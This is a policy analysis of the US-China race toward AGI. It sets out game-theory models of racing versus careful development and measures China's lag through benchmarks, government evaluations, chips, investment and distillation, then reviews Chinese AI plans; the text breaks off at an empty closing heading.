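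At q = 0.5, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too, because it gets 0.70 instead of 0.50. Mutual care is now stable, but so is a race, since a country that expects its rival to go fast should still go fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together. Being careful is the better choice if a country thinks there is at least a 43 percent chance that its rival will be careful. At q = 0.35, just above the threshold where mutual care becomes stable, it would need to be about 80 percent sure.

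The threshold also depends on how bad losing would be. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, b is 0 and the threshold is 0.5. If losing is a modest setback, with b at 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.1. Two officials who agree that the risk is 20 percent could disagree about whether to race against a careful rival, because one expects the winner to dominate the world and the other expects the loser to catch up. But even the official who fears losing more shouldn't race against a careful rival if the risk is above 50 percent, unless losing would be worse than the catastrophe.

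The countries may also disagree about the risk, and one optimistic government is enough to start a race. Suppose American leaders put q at 0.5 and Chinese leaders put it at 0.1, and each side knows what the other believes. China goes fast whatever the United States does, so the United States goes fast too, although it expects a race to be worth only 0.35.

### Whether the real race is a dilemma or a problem of trust

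*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It accepts two assumptions from the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project early, as in the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A system able to defeat any army would also be disastrous if its makers lost control, and it would probably have to improve too quickly for safety methods to keep up. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. All three dangers make racing less attractive, much as a higher q does in the worked game.

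It is less clear how much the two countries would have to trust each other to hold back. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Their general illustration gives each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a country would only need to be about 11 percent sure that the other would hold back.

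Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect, but this follows only if mutual restraint is worth much more than racing. Adding the dangers of war and a coup to the 10 percent risk would bring the first example closer to the second. Someone who thinks those dangers are small would still want a treaty that catches almost every violation.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that a larger potential catastrophe doesn't deter anyone once a race is under way. In the worked game, a country facing a fast rival compares (1 − q)(1 + b)/2 with (1 − q)b. The factor 1 − q cancels out, so the danger doesn't affect the choice. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which countries deploy AGI despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. He proposes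 making developers liable for the damage or sharing the winner's prize. No court could enforce such liability between the United States and China, but sharing the benefits could make coming second less bad, which would raise b.

The cancellation holds only if a race between two fast countries is no more dangerous than one fast country developing AGI alone. If competition made both cut more corners, the risk would be higher. In the worked game with b = 0.4, suppose one fast country creates a 50 percent risk. If a second fast one raised it above about 71 percent, being careful would be the better choice even against a fast rival.

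*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan, who reports that result, attributes its difference from his own to timing. They model the decision before a race begins, while he models what happens once the rival is already racing. The two findings are compatible, because an American official who is certain that China is going fast should follow Tan's reasoning, but it doesn't apply if China would slow down in return. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulating dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

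Some models make a prisoner's dilemma unavoidable by leaving out catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability growth, both countries do as little safety work as possible. The formula has no term for a disaster that harms both countries, so neither would slow down in this model, however great the danger. The paper justifies this by treating defeat as an immediate threat and misalignment as a more distant one. That is a claim about governments' priorities, and it needs evidence.

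Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that racing also makes the opponent more likely to race. The worked game leaves out this effect because each country chooses without seeing what the other does, whereas real governments can watch each other and respond.

### What verification would change

In the stag hunt at q = 0.5, inspections could make restraint possible by raising each country's confidence in the other above 43 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma at q = 0.1, confidence isn't enough, because a country does best by going fast even when it is certain its rival will be careful. Inspections help there only if they reveal cheating early enough for the rival to speed up too. A cheater gets 0.63 if it is caught in time and 0.90 if it isn't, compared with 0.70 from mutual care. Cheating is therefore worse on average than mutual care when the chance of being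 caught in time exceeds about 74 percent.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can't both follow a fixed policy of racing forever, and keeping pace with safety research is stable. At intermediate risk, the firms may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

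If the risk is the same however far capability gets ahead of safety, the two levels of risk that separate these outcomes are both proportional to the difference between the top speed of AI development and the speed of safety research. Halving that difference halves the level of risk at which restraint becomes possible. Faster safety research could therefore help rivals restrain each other as well as make their systems safer, but it doesn't guarantee restraint, because a race can remain stable too.

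Hidden progress makes restraint harder. A firm may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and the longer the delay, the further a cheater can get before its rival responds. At intermediate risk, restraint breaks down if the delay is too long, but if the risk is high enough, restraint can last however long the delay is.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, though possibly later than a monopolist would. If they learn of it slowly enough, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain. Faster detection can backfire when the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, because each may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop, and faster detection reduces the harm from waiting. Still faster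 detection removes this problem.

Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find it helpful, because their models give teams different kinds of information. In the older model, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice, whereas in the newer ones they learn what their rivals are doing and still have time to respond. A single inspection might therefore reveal both that China had slowed down, which could encourage American restraint, and that it was only a week behind, which could do the opposite.

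Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be relatively easy to detect because of the enormous data centers it would need. They admit that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could change this. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that civilian and military AI are so similar and mixed together that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as separate hardware, that make military systems recognizable. The need for such intrusive inspections is an especially serious problem for an agreement to develop AGI carefully, because inspectors would have to judge whether engineers had tested one model properly before training the next.

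In two other chapters, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps argues that a faster, more open race could be more stable, because a long period of uncertainty before AGI gives governments more opportunities to misjudge each other. Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. The models support Kreps on openness about conduct, but they give no reason to think that a faster race is safer.

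### What a lead would change

A country has no dilemma if its lead is large enough that it would win even if it were careful and its rival were fast. Being careful is then worth 1, while being fast is worth only 1 − q. Aschenbrenner's hope that a two-year lead would allow a six-month pause depends on the lead being that large. Smaller leads are harder to assess, because a careful leader might be overtaken.

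*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which carries none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Winning safely has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −C. If losing is worth nothing and chance plays only a small part in the result, the paper's formulas show that two equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C exceeds about 1.6. Each would pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 8.9.

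Now suppose one state, the leader, has a 90 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader would pause even against a racing rival once C was about 1, but the weaker state wouldn't pause until C reached about 3.7. Between those values the leader pauses and the weaker state races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The weaker state then wins about a third of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced. A lead therefore makes the world safer in this model, even though the weaker state takes more risks than the leader.

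In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a "pause" means slower, perfectly safe development of superintelligence, and one state still wins when both pause. They present the result as a case for a moratorium, but it is a stronger argument for careful development than for stopping.

In the laboratory experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants behaved somewhat like the weaker state. Pairs repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behavior and habits formed early all encouraged unsafe choices, and participants' willingness to take risks didn't fully explain those choices. However, each participant's risk was private, so they didn't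 face a shared catastrophe, and choices made for small stakes are weak evidence about how governments would behave. Still, the experiment suggests that increasing the American lead could make Chinese developers less careful.

### What the models leave out

The two-country models treat each country as one player, although the United States has several competing AI developers. If four companies each had an independent 90 percent chance of honoring an agreement to be careful, all four would honor it only 66 percent of the time. Competition at home can also use up a national lead, because an American company a year ahead of China may be only a month ahead of another American company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that dividing an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources toward speed. A government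 that could bind all its companies to the same safety rules would be closer to the single player in the models and could make a more credible promise to a rival.

Most of the models also assume that safety work slows a developer down. Some of it does, such as spending months looking for rare failures before releasing an AI system. But training a system to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. Suppose, in the worked game with q = 0.1 and b = 0.4, that this benefit gave a careful country a 43 percent chance of beating a fast one, instead of no chance. Even if careful development were still slower, it would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear.

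Finally, a country may not know whether it has a lead. Suppose the United States faces a fast rival, with the same values of q and b, and its lead is either completely secure or nonexistent. Being careful raises its payoff by 0.10 (from 0.90 to 1) if the lead is secure and lowers it by 0.27 (from 0.63 to 0.36) if there is no lead. It should therefore be careful only if it is at least 73 percent sure that the lead is secure. Public tests of released models may not justify that confidence, because the rival could be keeping a better model secret.

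## How large the US lead over China is, by measurement

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ partly because new models keep changing the ranking, and partly because "behind" can mean scoring lower, reaching the same score later, or doing worse on questions that developers have never seen. The United States also has far more money and better chips, while China has more electricity and installs more industrial robots.

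### Scores on public rankings

The newest comparison shows a wide gap. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score, called the Intelligence Index. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

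The gap looked much smaller in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports scores of 60 for both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and 63 for Claude Opus 5. But Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two measurements, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be 13 points worse than its predecessor, so much of the apparent change must come from the new scale. American companies also released stronger models during the autumn, but we can't tell from the two scores how much of the wider gap is due to them.

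A different test, however, showed the US lead shrinking in October. In Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison using LiveBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The 3 percent gap was down from 9 percent in May and was the smallest so far, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

The measured US lead also depends on the date of the comparison, because it looks smaller just after a big Chinese release and larger just before one. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the US lead might have collapsed. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models.

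Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives the most quoted figure, an American lead of 2.7 percent in March 2026, and says the gap has "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

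That percentage means very little, because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent without any model changing. The difference in points is more informative. Under the usual chess formula, a lead of d points multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(d/400), so a lead of 39 points means voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that the lead was more than 300 points in May 2023, which corresponds to at least 85 percent. The American advantage with voters has therefore shrunk. But people vote for the answer they like better, and on many everyday questions two good models are hard to tell apart even if one is much better at research or programming.

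### Turning a score into months

Measuring the lead in months avoids some of these problems. The lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's score. By this method, the research organization Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its Capabilities Index since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of the index in that period was American. A later Epoch comparison, reported by Tom's Hardware, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

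Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so the lag can be calculated in more than one way. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three. Suppose American models scored 150 in January and 156 in June, and a Chinese model scores 153 in September. Comparing it with the January model gives a lag of eight months, which is too long because the Chinese model is better. Comparing it with the June model gives three months, which is too short. A line drawn between the two American models reaches 153 in mid-March, giving a lag of five and a half months. The blogger prefers fitting smooth lines of this kind.

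Since September 2024 the frontier has risen 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. The same lag would equal more points if progress sped up, as in the earlier example of hyperbolic growth.

### Tests that developers have not seen

A developer can improve its score on a public test by training on similar questions, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes buying data for the tests on which a company trails as standard practice in the industry. Private tests are harder to prepare for. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, uses both kinds. These are some of the results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in percent:

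| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming test and 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private programming test.

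This suggests, but doesn't prove, that public tests overstate Chinese models' abilities. PortBench may just be harder, and harder tests separate models more. The pattern also appears among US models. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on the public programming test but scores 17 points lower than it on the private one.

From its combined test results, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, a lag of four months. Two months earlier, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

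Kimi K3 had its best ranking in July, the same month it did badly in a government test of cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable public American or other closed models managed six and seven. In a second test, which asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models gained it for 20 flaws on average.

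These cyber results probably understate Kimi K3's ability somewhat. The testers limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), which penalizes models that need more. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the measured gap is larger than the public would notice. In July, UK AISI made a broader estimate that open models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

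### Why "open" does not mean "Chinese"

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Most leading American models are closed and many leading Chinese ones are open, so writers often treat the lag of open models behind closed ones as China's lag behind the United States.

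Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. An earlier edition of its comparison put the gap at three months. Both figures are well below Epoch's average of seven months for China's lag behind the US, but that average goes back to 2023. The two comparisons also group models differently, since some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 4, and some American companies, such as Thinking Machines, publish open ones.

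Whenever the best open model is Chinese, China's lag can't be longer than the open-model lag measured in the same way, because China's best model must be at least as good. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at its release. That suggests a Chinese lag closer to four months than seven in the first half of 2026. However, Epoch also gives the average open gap as 8 points, which is seven months of progress at the frontier's average speed. New models raise scores in jumps, so averaging the gap in points can give a different result from averaging it in months.

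Estimates by politicians and policy analysts cover a similar range. In June, David Sacks spoke of a lead of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, mentioned three to six months in an August letter to the Commerce Department. He also complained that CAISI no longer publishes its results on how Chinese models could manipulate content. A CNAS report estimated three to 12 months, according to a summary on the Chinese website Huxiu, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026).

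### Money, chips, electricity and people

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* adds that Chinese state guidance funds, which invest public money in chosen industries, complicate the comparison. Leaving them out understates China's total investment, but the funds would have had to put more than $270 billion into AI that year to close the gap.

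The United States also has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk. This is a weak measure of compute because a small server building counts the same as a giant AI site. Chip performance is a better measure. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the workload. By these specifications, China would need 17 to 25 Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. The Nvidia chip also moves data to and from its memory about five times as fast.

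China could in principle make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but its chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training, according to the consultant Paul Triolo in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). This shortage also limits the value of China's large electricity supply. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run. But Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that power can't replace missing chips and memory. If Chinese factories eventually make enough chips, electricity could become a real advantage.

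The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to The Next Web. But most of those already there may be staying. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so a long fall in arrivals would eventually hurt American developers. For now, American companies pay about eight times as much as Chinese ones and offer more compute for experiments.

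### Adoption, open models and robots

The American lead looks much less secure in AI use than in models. Stanford's index ranks the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28.3 percent, so having the best models hasn't made Americans the heaviest users. The ranking doesn't put China ahead, since the countries above the United States include much smaller ones.

China leads in open models, which people can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best of these in November 2026, and Tom's Hardware says that anyone who wants the most capable AI on their own machine will usually choose a Chinese model. Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, are priced up to 17 times lower than comparable American ones, according to Huxiu's summary of the CNAS report. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the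 use of Chinese models worldwide, although it rated DeepSeek's products behind American models in performance, cost and security.

China's strongest lead is in factories, where it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as the United States. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI, so the figure measures China's capacity to automate more than its success in using AI so far.

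### How export controls act on the lag

Chip controls work mainly by leaving Chinese developers with less compute for training new models and for the experiments that lead to better methods. They can also lengthen the time between releases, which increases the average lag even if each new model is no further behind the frontier at launch. Suppose a company's flagship is always six months behind at launch. If the company launches a new one every six months, its lag grows to 12 months before the next launch and averages nine. If it launches every 12 months, the lag grows to 18 months and averages 12. China's overall lag would grow by less, because its companies launch at different times.

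The controls have loosened in one respect and tightened in another during 2026. In January the Commerce Department set conditions for licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has about as much raw computing power as the H100, which has needed a license for China since 2022, so the change opened a legal route to chips of a kind the controls were meant to keep out. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of that chip's shipments to American customers. An outside laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers to stop unauthorized remote use. If Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, for example, it could send up to 200,000 to China, though Chinese customers might buy fewer.

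Chinese companies could also use better chips without importing them. The export rules covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, according to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A rule the Commerce Department issued on November 16, 2026, restricts this by requiring a license for chips in any data center abroad that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also requires licenses for sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission.

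President Trump still favors selling China less advanced chips. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said on the day of the new rule, as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

### What distillation contributes

American companies say part of China's progress comes from distillation, or training on the answers of American models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Its earlier accusation involved 16 million exchanges. OpenAI has also accused people associated with Moonshot of distillation, and the FBI and two other US security agencies supported the general accusation on September 8. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's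 architecture.

The number of exchanges shows how much copying Anthropic suspects, but not how much it improved any Chinese model. The increase could come partly from better detection. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that relies on unnamed sources, gives stronger evidence that copying helped. It says safeguards against distillation slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. One source says Moonshot has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If so, two companies' defenses can't stop distillation while rivals' models remain easier to copy.

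Kimi K3's poor results in cyberattacks are also consistent with the charge of distillation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers as a possible explanation. If a model refuses to write attack code, another model trained on its outputs gets no examples of that code and could be weak in this area. But a developer that had spent less effort on cyber skills would get the same result.

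Distillation and compute probably matter at different stages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation will take effect first, because they hinder post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks. Limits on compute should take effect later, in the large pretraining runs that give a new flagship model its basic abilities. The division may be less clear in practice. Qian cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute will rise from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent by late 2026. If Chinese developers make the same shift, a chip shortage will slow both stages.

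### Whether the controls are working

The best evidence that compute limits matter is Moonshot's own expectation of slower releases. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the gap between major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more if the company lost all its overseas compute, and that China didn't have enough capacity to replace it. But Moonshot is only one company, and it is more exposed than most because it prefers to rent compute abroad. Reports that GLM-5.5 is late are weaker evidence of the new rule's effect, since Z.ai had planned a November release and the rule took effect only on November 19.

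Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence draws the opposite conclusion from the narrow gap on LiveBench, arguing that Chinese developers are finding ways to improve their models on the hardware they have, which could weaken the effect of the controls. Z.ai, for instance, responded to its delay by releasing GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

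The history of the lag doesn't show whether the chip export controls have slowed China. Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of the frontier since 2023, with the controls in force throughout. Without them, China might have caught up completely, or the lag might have been the same. The controls also had a large loophole until November, because Chinese developers could rent the chips they couldn't import.

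Chan expects the American lead to widen in the short run, but he thinks the pressure could eventually make China's industry less dependent on foreign supplies, because developers will adapt their software to Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the controls will have given the United States a temporary lead but also created a stronger competitor in chips.

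### Who leads on each measure

None of these measures directly shows who will build AGI first, but they bear on the different meanings of winning as follows.

| Measure | Leader | Figure | Meaning of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability of released models | United States | Seven months ahead on average since 2023 | Keeping a lead in models |
| Simulated cyberattacks | United States | 28.5 steps against 17, July 2026 | Military dominance |
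| Private investment | United States | $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, 2025 | Building AGI first; keeping a lead in models |
| Advanced chips | United States | One Nvidia Rubin equals 17 to 25 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT on paper | Building AGI first; keeping a lead in models |
| Researchers | United States, with far fewer arrivals | 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers stayed, 2019 to 2025 | Building AGI first; keeping a lead in models |
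| Electricity | China | About twice American output | Building AGI first, if China gets enough chips |
| Best open-weight model | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Setting technical standards |
| Adoption of AI | Other countries ahead of the United States | United States 24th, at 28.3 percent | Diffusion |
| Industrial robots | China | 54 percent of installations, 2024 | Diffusion, in manufacturing |

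## What Chinese plans aim at, and how the race became the US view

The most direct public evidence of what the Chinese government wants from AI comes from three government plans, which put far more emphasis on using AI than on AGI. Model scores don't show the government's aim, because it would support companies such as DeepSeek whether it hoped to build AGI first or to put cheap AI in every factory. The aim matters for American policy because, in the game-theory models, a country that is certain its rival is going fast has little reason to be careful.

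### The plan of 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, provides an English version in *Full Translation* (2017). The plan's language is openly competitive. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition", wanted to build "China's first-mover advantage" and hoped to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology by 2030.

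The targets are mostly about industry. The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, which requires growth of about 21 percent a year over the decade. None of the dated targets is for a machine that can do most of what people can do.

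One passage in the list of research topics comes closer, because it mentions intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But it is weak evidence of a plan to build AGI, because the topic is hybrid intelligence, which combines people and machines, and it is one item in a long list that includes quantum computing and self-driving ships.

The State Council also listed China's weaknesses, including basic theory, high-end chips and software. China therefore already wanted to reduce them five years before the United States restricted chip exports, though the restrictions made this much more urgent.

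### "AI Plus" and its adoption targets

In August 2025 the State Council published a second plan, known as "AI Plus", to spread AI through the economy and society. It covers science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation, and its tasks include crop breeding, elder care and disaster warnings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the plan as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025).

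The plan's best-known targets are for adoption of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The targets don't specify whether these are percentages of people, companies or devices. AI-powered smartphones count as smart terminal devices, so much of the progress could come from people replacing their old phones. Meeting the targets would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made factories or hospitals more productive.

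A related plan for manufacturing is more concrete. According to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, the government will select 1,000 companies as examples for others. It also wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose AI models.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, points out that "AI Plus" doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. But the State Council also asked for new model architectures, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. These would help spread AI, and an AGI project would need them too.

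### The current five-year plan

In March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI.

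The mention of AGI is cautious. In Transformer's translation, China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a machine with many uses more than one that outthinks people.

The government is much firmer about chips. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) reports that it promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, particularly in semiconductors. He compares the effort to build a nearly self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. Chinese companies supplied almost 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of that market before 2023.

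The government also wants to make fuller use of the chips China already has. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the plan would move companies from their own small data centers to large shared ones and route work to sites with spare capacity. About 28 percent of Chinese organizations' computing is in the cloud by one state-backed estimate, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

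Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" to the US AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to develop and spread it quickly. They differ mainly over the role of the state. The Trump administration wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants to direct and supply them. One of his examples of competitive language is weaker than it looks, because in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the call to win the initiative in "fierce international competition" appears in an opening chapter about China's development as a whole.

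### What Chinese companies say about AGI

Some Chinese executives talk about AGI much as American ones do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The head of Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, has also said the company wants to build AGI.

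Chinese AI companies spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Chan.

Small budgets are weak evidence that these companies aren't serious about AGI. A company that badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips would look for more efficient methods, publish models to attract users, and earn money from applications, as Chinese developers now do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for companies with so few advanced chips and so little capital. That explains their current strategy, but not what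 they would do with more chips and capital.

Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, China's investment in robots is also an investment in AGI research, though American analysts usually count it as diffusion.

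### Two readings of Beijing's aims

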